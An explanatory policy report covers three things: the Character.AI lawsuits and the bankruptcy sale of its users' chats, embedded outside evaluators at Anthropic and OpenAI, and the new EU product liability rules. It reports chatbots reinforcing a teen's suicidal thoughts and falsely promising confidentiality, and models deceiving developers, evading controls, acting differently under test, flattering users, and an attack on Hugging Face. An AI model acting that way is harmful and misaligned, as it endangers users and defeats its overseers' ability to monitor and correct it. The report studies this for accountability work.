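Character.AI is an app in which people chat with invented characters, from cartoon figures to supposed therapists. Character Technologies, founded by two former Google researchers in 2021, develops and operates the app. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and chose a buyer for the app seven weeks later. If a court approves the sale, the app will stay online under a new owner, but people it has already harmed will probably have to claim from whatever money the old company has left.

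### Megan Garcia's lawsuit

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn her son into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, as Jones (2026) recounts in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. Her claims included defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive trade practices.

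The design claim depended on whether an app is a product. In much of American law, the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was not careless. Garcia would have lost that advantage if the court had treated Character.AI as a service or a collection of ideas. The company also argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's words.

In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The EU's new product liability law avoids the dispute over whether an app is a product by counting software as one.

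Google objected that it had not built or run the app, but Conway allowed a claim against it as a component supplier. Such a supplier can be liable if its part is defective, or if it plays a substantial role in fitting the part into a product that becomes defective as a result. Garcia alleged that the technology behind Character.AI came from Google. In August 2024, Google had rehired both founders and paid for a licence to the company's technology.

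This part of the ruling offers people harmed by a small operator's assistant a way to pursue claims against a larger company further up the supply chain. But, like the ruling in Starbuck's case against Google, it only let the claims go forward, and no jury ever heard them.

### What the settlement left open

Garcia and the companies announced in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, and the case ended in October. They did not publish the terms. Garcia had good reasons to settle, since a trial and appeals could have taken years and she might have lost, but other users gained much less from the settlement.

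No court decided whether the app was defective or whether Google was responsible for it. Conway's ruling does not bind other judges, though they may find it persuasive. A family that sues over a similar death must still prove that the app was defective, and must ask for the internal documents again. Jones adds that nobody outside the company knows whether it still has Sewell's chats or used them to train its models.

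The public also cannot tell whether the settlement required any change to the app. Character Technologies had already stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025, measures it called "extraordinary steps" (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The state attorneys general investigating the company found them incomplete. They also pointed out that the restrictions were voluntary, so a future owner could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

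Chatbots also continued to pose as therapists despite complaints. In June 2025, 22 organisations signed a complaint about them. In a report published in January 2026, a researcher described testing the five most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters on Character.AI, all of which promised that the conversation was confidential. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) describes both documents, which the Consumer Federation of America later sent to the bankruptcy judge. In October 2026, the US Justice Department's bankruptcy office quoted a similar promise from a Character.AI chatbot, which called itself a "safe, confidential space".

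Users create many of the characters, so removing one therapist character leaves the others online. The company controlled the model and the filters, so it could have tried to stop every character from falsely promising confidentiality. By the time of the bankruptcy, people had told these characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and the company held the records of those conversations.

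### Bankruptcy, and forty attorneys general

On 12 October 2026 Character Technologies filed for US Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed the bankruptcy on high legal costs, the struggle to become profitable and potential investors' worries about lawsuits. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* reported that he told the court 46 states and territories were investigating the company.

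Lawsuits and investigations therefore contributed to the bankruptcy but were not its only cause. The company also said AI entertainment was costly to develop. About 12 million people still used the app each month, for an average of two hours a day.

Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and Washington, D.C., sent the court a 28-page notice. It was not a lawsuit or a formal objection, Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains, but it warned buyers about the problems they would have to address and reserved the states' right to object later. The states set nine conditions for any buyer, according to Rijo's *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (2026). They included:

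- effective age checks;
- the removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors or lawyers;
- no training of models on chats beyond what users had agreed to;
- advertising opt-outs that apply to a user's whole account instead of a single device.

The states and the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, then objected to the company's proposed rules for the auction. On 30 October Judge Brendan Shannon indicated that he would overrule the objections, and he issued the rules on 4 November. But the auction moved from 23 November to 1 December, and the company dropped a clause that would have treated a creditor's silence as consent to the sale, Rijo reported in *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (2026). Shannon had decided only how the company could hold the auction, so the states could still oppose the sale itself.

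### The privacy ombudsman

American bankruptcy law gives personal data some protection. A company that has promised its customers not to pass on their data can sell it only if the sale is consistent with that promise, or after an ombudsman has been appointed and a judge has considered the sale. In the second case, the judge must also find that nobody has shown the sale would break other laws.

Character Technologies' earlier promises were therefore important. The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. The US Trustee called the policy "ambiguous" and asked for an ombudsman to advise the court (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). The attorneys general went further and said the company had told consumers it would not sell their personal information.

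At the October hearing Shannon encouraged the company to consider appointing an ombudsman but did not require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), which relies on an MLex report. He later ordered the appointment, and by 18 November the US Trustee had chosen Lucy Thomson, a data privacy specialist. Oregon's justice department called her an "independent watchdog" in *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026).

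Thomson can advise Shannon on how the sale would affect users' privacy, but she cannot block it. She had less than three weeks before the hearing to examine a transfer involving more than 21 million US accounts. Unlike an auditor under the DSA, however, she advises a judge who must make a decision soon after hearing from her.

### A buyer registered the day before

The company divided its assets between two sales. Disney offered $20 million for some of the company's legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology. The deal did not include users' data. The app, brand, AI models and accounts were to go to another buyer.

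On 14 November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been registered in Delaware the day before, to make the opening bid of $10 million in its bankruptcy auction. According to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, the company asked the court to keep the name of the firm's financial backer confidential because publishing it could reveal the backer's investment strategy. After the auction, Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, named the firm's owner as Octave Fund I, a venture fund managed by Octave Advisors of New York.

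Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale in late November. They warned that the buyer would not have to follow the existing privacy policies or honour requests to delete data, and that it could resell the data. They also complained that bidders had received information about the company's safety failures and legal risks that the court had not seen, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The court needs that information to decide which safeguards the sale requires, at least as much as bidders need it to set a price.

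Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million. Shannon is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

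### What "free and clear" means

The company wants to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The buyer would take the assets without the old debts, and anyone with a claim would have to seek payment from the proceeds of the sale instead.

If a bankrupt company sells a mortgaged warehouse free and clear, the bank loses its claim on the building but is paid from the price. The same treatment can extend to claims unrelated to a loan. In 2003 the federal appeals court that covers Delaware held that the buyer of Trans World Airlines did not take on discrimination claims by the airline's former staff. Courts allow such sales because bidders who risked inheriting unpredictable lawsuits would offer less, which would leave less for all the creditors.

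The contract Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November requires a court order before the sale closes, finding that Smirks and Pangs has no liability for "any user interactions", as Rijo reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026). The company and the buyer may have changed the terms since the auction.

Suppose a character encourages one girl to harm herself in August 2026 and another in February 2027, using the same model and almost the same words. If the court approves the sale on those terms, the first girl has a claim against the bankrupt company, and the second can sue the new owner.

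The case is harder if a girl was harmed in August but her parents find the chats only in February. Free-and-clear orders do not always bind people who had no fair chance to object. In 2016 a federal appeals court in New York refused to let the new General Motors use such an order against car owners if the old company had not told them about faulty ignition switches. That ruling does not bind a Delaware court, but the parents could make a similar argument if Character Technologies knew of the danger and never warned them.

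### Who pays the people already harmed

A bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against the company, and an injured person must submit a claim by a deadline. Secured lenders are paid first, from the assets that back their loans. The costs of the bankruptcy and certain priority debts come next. Ordinary creditors, who usually include injured users as well as unpaid suppliers, share what remains in proportion to what they are owed.

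The winning bids include $44.7 million in cash. The final claims are not yet known, so the other figures in this example are invented. Suppose that secured loans, costs and priority debts take $14.7 million, leaving $30 million, and that suppliers and other ordinary creditors are owed $40 million.

| Injured users' valid claims | All ordinary claims | Share paid | Payment on a $1 million claim |
|---|---|---|---|
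| $10 million | $50 million | 60% | $600,000 |
| $60 million | $100 million | 30% | $300,000 |
| $260 million | $300 million | 10% | $100,000 |

Unlike in the airline example, each additional victim takes money from the other victims, and the new owner pays nothing extra.

The company's insurance may cover some of an injured user's claims. The user can also still sue the founders or Google, because the pause on lawsuits generally protects only the bankrupt company. Conway's ruling on component suppliers therefore matters more now than when she made it. A parent who could once have relied on a judgment against Character Technologies may now need one against Google, and no court has yet decided that Google is liable.

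Users can speak up in the bankruptcy case. For example, a guardian filed a statement about the sale on behalf of a child identified as A.D. State authorities can usually continue their cases, but they have to join the other creditors to collect a fine.

### Whether a buyer inherits safety promises

A new owner takes over the company's software but is not automatically bound by the company's past assurances. In the November contract, Character Technologies made promises to the buyer about users' consent, age checks, children and its dealings with the attorneys general. Those promises end when the sale closes, and the contract does not commit the buyer to any privacy or safety rules afterwards.

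The company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs was "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of the app. A user could hardly enforce such a general statement, especially as the seller made it on the buyer's behalf. If the new owner repeats this commitment to customers and then breaks it, a consumer protection authority could treat the claim as deceptive.

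Laws that apply to anyone who runs a companion chatbot are more reliable. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires the operator to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. The operator must also have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for directing users at risk to crisis services. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or making sexual suggestions.

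SB 243 also lets people harmed by a violation sue to stop it and claim the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus reasonable lawyers' fees. The fixed minimum helps people whose losses are hard to value, such as a parent whose child has heard something disturbing from a toy. Under New York's companion chatbot law, only the attorney general can seek penalties, so a user there has to persuade the attorney general to act or find another legal basis for a claim.

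California's rules for children apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, and children can lie about their age. The attorneys general counted 2.1 million US Character.AI accounts whose users had declared themselves under 18, but warned that the company might have classified other children's data as adult data. Without effective age checks, those children would miss the protections meant for them.

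The states argued in their November objection that the platform could not be sold without the safeguards these laws require. Even if Shannon rejects that argument, the laws will apply to the new owner from its first day. Shannon would have to write any stricter condition into the order approving the sale.

### Deleting models trained on unlawfully used data

The attorneys general asked Shannon to exclude certain sensitive data from the sale, along with the models trained on it, which goes further than a ban on selling children's chats. Character Technologies states in its documentation that it trains its models on people's conversations. Kentucky's attorney general, who sued the company in January 2026, alleges that it collected data from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent and used what they disclosed to improve its model.

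The company says it will not transfer under-18s' accounts or data to Smirks and Pangs. This meets part of the objection, but the sale includes the models, and deleting a chat does not remove its effect on a model already trained on it. Showing that the effect has gone would be as difficult as showing that ChatGPT can no longer falsely accuse Arve Hjalmar Holmen of a crime.

Deleting the whole model avoids that difficulty. Lawyers call this *algorithmic disgorgement*, because the company gives up both the data and what it gained from it. A fine may be less than the model is worth, but a company cannot profit from a model it has to delete.

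The states cite two FTC orders. One required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to destroy models and algorithms it had built with biometric information from users' pictures. The other, in 2022, required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy certain children's data and any models built with personal information that their weight-loss programme had collected from children under 13. The second case is closer to Kentucky's allegations because it also concerned young children's data.

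Both companies accepted these orders in settlements with the FTC. The orders show that a regulator can get a model deleted, but not that a bankruptcy judge will order deletion when creditors are waiting to be paid. No court has yet found that Character Technologies trained its models unlawfully. The Consumer Federation of America also raised model deletion in its letter to Shannon, but did not ask him for a specific order.

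Deletion would also reduce what the buyer would pay. Part of that loss would fall on injured users, who rank among the ordinary creditors. A parent might reasonably accept less money to keep a child's confessions out of a commercial model, but another parent with medical bills might not.

Jones wants the court to pause the sale of the data and the models until it knows how the company built them. According to the states' filings, the company told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. If those records are good, Shannon could exclude only the models trained on data that the company had no right to use, rather than having to sell or delete them all. But examining the records takes time, and the company loses money every week the sale is delayed.

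### The case for the sale

Character Technologies denies that the deal is a sale of data. It says that Smirks and Pangs is buying the app to run it, and that user data moves with it so that users can keep their accounts, characters and past conversations. Without a buyer, the app might close, and people who talk to a character every day would lose it with little warning. The auction also raised the price well above the opening bid of $10 million, which benefits creditors.

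These are good arguments for letting the app have a new owner. A working company with an identifiable owner is also easier to regulate than one that has closed. The attorneys general did not ask for the app to be shut down, and most of their conditions are compatible with running it.

But a buyer can keep users' accounts working without being free to resell their conversations. If Smirks and Pangs intends only to run the app, it would give up little by accepting a ban on resale and a duty to honour deletion requests. These limits would matter more to a buyer that wanted the chats for advertising, and the price might fall if bidders had counted on that use. Shannon could include the limits in his order, but under the November contract the order must not impose obligations the buyer has not accepted. If he insists, Smirks and Pangs may try to withdraw, and the company would then have to turn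 to its backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, or restart the sale.

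## Auditors inside AI companies: what they may examine, publish and require

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. These auditors can examine records that PIRG and the broadcasters never saw, but the companies set the limits, and the auditors cannot order repairs. They look mainly for severe dangers, such as a model that deceives its developer, rather than for bad advice or false accusations. The yearly DSA audit that OpenAI must arrange for ChatGPT is more relevant to these everyday failures, but it might not cover ordinary conversations.

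### Why testing the finished model was not enough

Until recently, outside evaluators often received a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a group that tests whether models deceive their developers, described three weaknesses of this arrangement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can do serious damage inside the company before the public uses it. Much depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, which an evaluator cannot judge from the model alone. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual.

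External evaluators also needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, which OpenAI said it used to check confidentiality and accuracy. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from their contracts. They signed non-disclosure agreements, and anything they learned from an unreleased model counted as confidential. OpenAI offered to pay all of them, whatever they found, and some declined payment.

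In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Apollo Research argues that the problem arose too early in development for tests of the finished model to have caught it. That September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Sam Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI.

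### METR at Anthropic

METR is a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Six METR employees have company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can make them leave out certain sensitive information.

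Such omissions can be large. Three weeks after the announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so and to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

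METR also published a disagreement with a report from that August, in which Anthropic described the risks from its models' role in AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could publish this doubt even if Anthropic objected, but had no power to make the company act on it.

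Some critics think METR is too close to Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, some of whom share a research centre with it. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR does have its own funding, with commitments of about $71 million raised in the six months to August 2026, but AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

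Amodei's comparison with banks overstates METR's authority, because a bank supervisor works for a public authority that can punish the bank, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company invited them. METR had earlier rejected a similar description of its work. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

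Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it may have more to lose from a damaging report than METR does.

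### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own task:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) extends this question to training, testing and use inside the company.
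- METR looks for unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce, a non-profit research group, spends six weeks checking whether OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, helps OpenAI monitor and correct training. Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers.

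Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement that lets Transluce staff examine a handful of models from early December, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' written reasoning, records of earlier tests and some of OpenAI's safety arguments. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no fee, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

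Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI has not released, so if it discovered that one of them was deceiving its developers, the public would not learn this from the report.

Apollo Research cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. It can disclose that OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI also cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. These terms are better than those in 2025, when publishing anything required OpenAI's approval.

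They still fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

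Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI started them voluntarily and the partners are credible, but he thinks Goodfire's task looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests some independence, but an auditor has a potential conflict of interest when its client might buy it.

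Transluce's complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Under conditions that Delaware's attorney general announced in October 2025, this committee can require safety measures and stop a release. The committee comes closer than any of the four assessors to having the power to order a repair, but it is part of OpenAI's governance and has no duty to act on Transluce's advice.

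### The case for confidentiality

Anthropic says it keeps some evidence secret because information about safeguards could help people misuse a model, and because details of training and computing power are commercially sensitive. It said its redactions in METR's October assessment removed information that could "accelerate other AI developers". Withholding such information could also serve safety if faster competition leaves less time for caution.

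Sharing secrets with more organisations also gives thieves more places to steal them from. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models. It believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive.

These arguments are strong for training methods and unrepaired weaknesses, but much weaker for everyday failures. OpenAI could publish how many people had complained about invented accusations, and how many of those accusations ChatGPT still repeated, without helping a rival build a better model. A company can also give a full report to someone with authority and a shorter one to the public, as OpenAI does with its board committee. The DSA requires something similar with a regulator.

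### Everyday failures and "critical" incidents

OpenAI says its first embedded assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". None of the announced tasks includes reading the public's complaints or checking what happened to users ChatGPT had flagged as at risk, so the assessors would probably have missed the warning signs in Adam Raine's conversations. A review like Transluce's might have helped more with the sycophantic update of April 2025, by noticing that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy.

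The companies' published safety plans have a similar focus. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its plan under California law, concentrates on cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model.

There are good reasons to give severe risks priority. Nobody outside the company can watch a model mislead its developers during training, and few people have the skills to investigate this. A journalist, by contrast, can discover that an assistant names the wrong pope without any inside access. But some everyday failures are just as hard to see from outside. For example, only OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account.

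An auditor already inside the company could also test directly for repeated failures. For example, it could take 200 complaints about false statements from the previous year, put the question behind each one to the current model in several wordings, and publish the share that still produced false answers.

Incident-reporting laws do not fill the gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. The law recognises four kinds:

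1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. It must also take one of several listed forms, such as help with a biological weapon.

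New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

None of the earlier cases would clearly meet the Californian definition. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people, and no developer had lost control of a model as the law defines it. Grok's three million sexualised images would not count as a catastrophe either, because the definition covers only the damage from a single incident. A failure that harms one person at a time can therefore continue indefinitely without a report.

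From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of frontier models to undergo an independent audit every year, the first such duty in any US state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers cannot cancel this audit as they could a pilot. But the law resembles those in California and New York, so its auditors will probably focus on plans for preventing catastrophes rather than on records of complaints.

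### Whether the EU audit covers ordinary chats

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It must assess and reduce risks including illegal content, harm to minors, damage to users' mental well-being and violations of fundamental rights. These risks cover far more of the harms in the earlier cases than the pilots at OpenAI do.

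The designation, however, rests on ChatGPT's search function. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search in the EU, more than three times the threshold of 45 million. But many conversations never involve a web search, so the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) observe in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions.

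One reading of the rules excludes ordinary chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine point to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging service. By analogy, OpenAI would have to assess how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites web pages, but not what it writes to a teenager who confides in it.

The other reading relies on Article 34, which also covers a service's "related systems", a phrase also at issue in the dispute over Grok and X. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating chat as a related system. ChatGPT's functions are harder to separate than Snapchat's, because a user can move between chat and search within one conversation. They add that even if this argument fails, OpenAI must still consider how its model's design affects the information that search users receive.

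In Arve Hjalmar Holmen's case, ChatGPT appears to have invented the murders without searching the web, and it stopped repeating them once it began to search. On the narrow reading, the audit would cover web search but not the function that produced the false story. Adam Raine's conversations would probably fall outside the audit too.

The Commission can clarify this as it begins to supervise OpenAI, but an audit will take time. The first platforms took on these duties in August 2023 and published their audits in November 2024. On the same timetable, OpenAI would publish the first audit of ChatGPT in about April 2028.

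Researchers may be quicker, because the designation also brings ChatGPT under the DSA's data access rules. AlgorithmWatch is already using those rules to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites. Researchers who can request only public data will learn less about ChatGPT than about X, because most conversations with ChatGPT are private.

The arrangements already in place or about to begin compare as follows:

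| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots | DSA audit of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff | OpenAI, within legal limits on ties |
| Who pays | METR has its own funding; AI companies give it free use of models | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers its computing costs | OpenAI |
| Scope | Severe risks and safety practices | Behaviour and safeguards of models in training and internal use | OpenAI's duties under the DSA, including risks to minors and mental well-being |
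| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, records and, for some, staff | All relevant data and premises, and answers to questions |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish; Transluce must omit results on internal-only models | OpenAI must publish the audit report |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove sensitive information; METR can disclose that it did | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information; Transluce and Apollo Research can explain the effect | OpenAI can shorten the public version; the Commission receives the full one |
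| Power to require a fix | None | None for the assessors; a board committee receives Transluce's full findings | None for the auditor; the Commission can fine OpenAI for a breach |

### When audits change what companies do

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audits in fields such as finance, health and the environment. It concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make algorithm developers accountable, and that much depended on how governments organised the audits. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) examined audits by regulators, journalists, academics, law firms, consultancies and campaign groups, and found that only some of them led to accountability.

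The best evidence about auditor independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 of these factories. One group got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

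The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each change mattered. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and the DSA lets OpenAI choose and pay its auditor. A regulator could instead assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a levy on all developers. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

The Gujarat auditors also had an advantage that AI auditors lack, because they could measure smoke with an instrument and compare it with a legal limit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is premature to talk of "auditing" the risk that people lose control of AI. Companies do not make standardised claims about this risk that someone could check, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. In METR's October assessment, for example, much of the redacted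 evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain what it meant.

Researchers have begun to propose standards. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest four levels of assurance, from a short audit with limited information to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Transluce will describe its working conditions according to a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should help readers compare its pilot with others. Auditors would find it easier to start with everyday failures, because they can usually establish whether an assistant described a refund rule correctly or accused the wrong man.

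A good audit also has little effect if the organisation can reject it, as New York's technology office did with the Comptroller's recommendations about MyCity. OpenAI's response to a review in 2025 was more encouraging. Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify, the company asked outside experts to review its tests for dangerous uses. It changed the tests in response, published the recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others.

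OpenAI did this voluntarily. Under the DSA, it will have to answer a critical audit, and the Commission can use the answer when deciding whether to investigate. The following year's auditor can check whether OpenAI made the changes it promised and whether those changes stopped the failure.

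## The EU's new product liability law: compensation, from whom and for what

From 9 December 2026, people in the EU injured by a defective AI assistant will be able to claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. The new rules also override the liability limits in developers' terms. But they cover only death, injury, damaged property and lost private data. They don't cover purely financial losses or damage to reputation, so they would not have helped Jake Moffatt or Wolf River Electric. It is also unclear whether a harmful answer counts as a defect, because the law treats software, but not information, as a product.

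### Which countries and which assistants

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December. It covers products that companies put on the EU market after 8 December, a date that the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected from 9 December.

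Many states are likely to be late. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written the directive into national law by August. Twelve states had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a blog for small businesses. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot use the directive itself against a company, but the courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

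An assistant already on the market stays under the old rules until its maker substantially modifies it. Unless product safety law sets another threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the nature of the danger, creates a new one or increases the risk. Replacing the model behind ChatGPT might qualify, while adding a line to the system prompt usually would not. Early lawsuits may therefore begin by disputing when the assistant became a new product.

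### Software is a product, but information is not

The directive explicitly covers software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and gives AI systems as an example. Lawyers had long disputed whether the 1985 rules covered software. Free assistants are covered if a company supplies them commercially, but open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity is not.

The directive's introductory notes, called recitals, add that information is not a product and that the rules should not apply to the content of files such as e-books. The EU's highest court reached a similar result in 2021, when it held that harmful advice does not make a newspaper a defective product, as Mantrov explains in *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered*. An Austrian newspaper, Krone, had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of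 two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction.

A developer can argue that a chatbot's medical advice is no different from a newspaper's, although an assistant computes new text for each user while a newspaper prints what somebody wrote. The recitals refer to damage that software causes "through its execution", and under them a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected, harmful behaviour. *Unsettled Law* (2024) makes a related argument about the United States, where courts have resisted applying product liability to the content of books. It distinguishes generative models from books because a model adapts to one person, rather than addressing a broad audience, and may tell that person what they want to hear.

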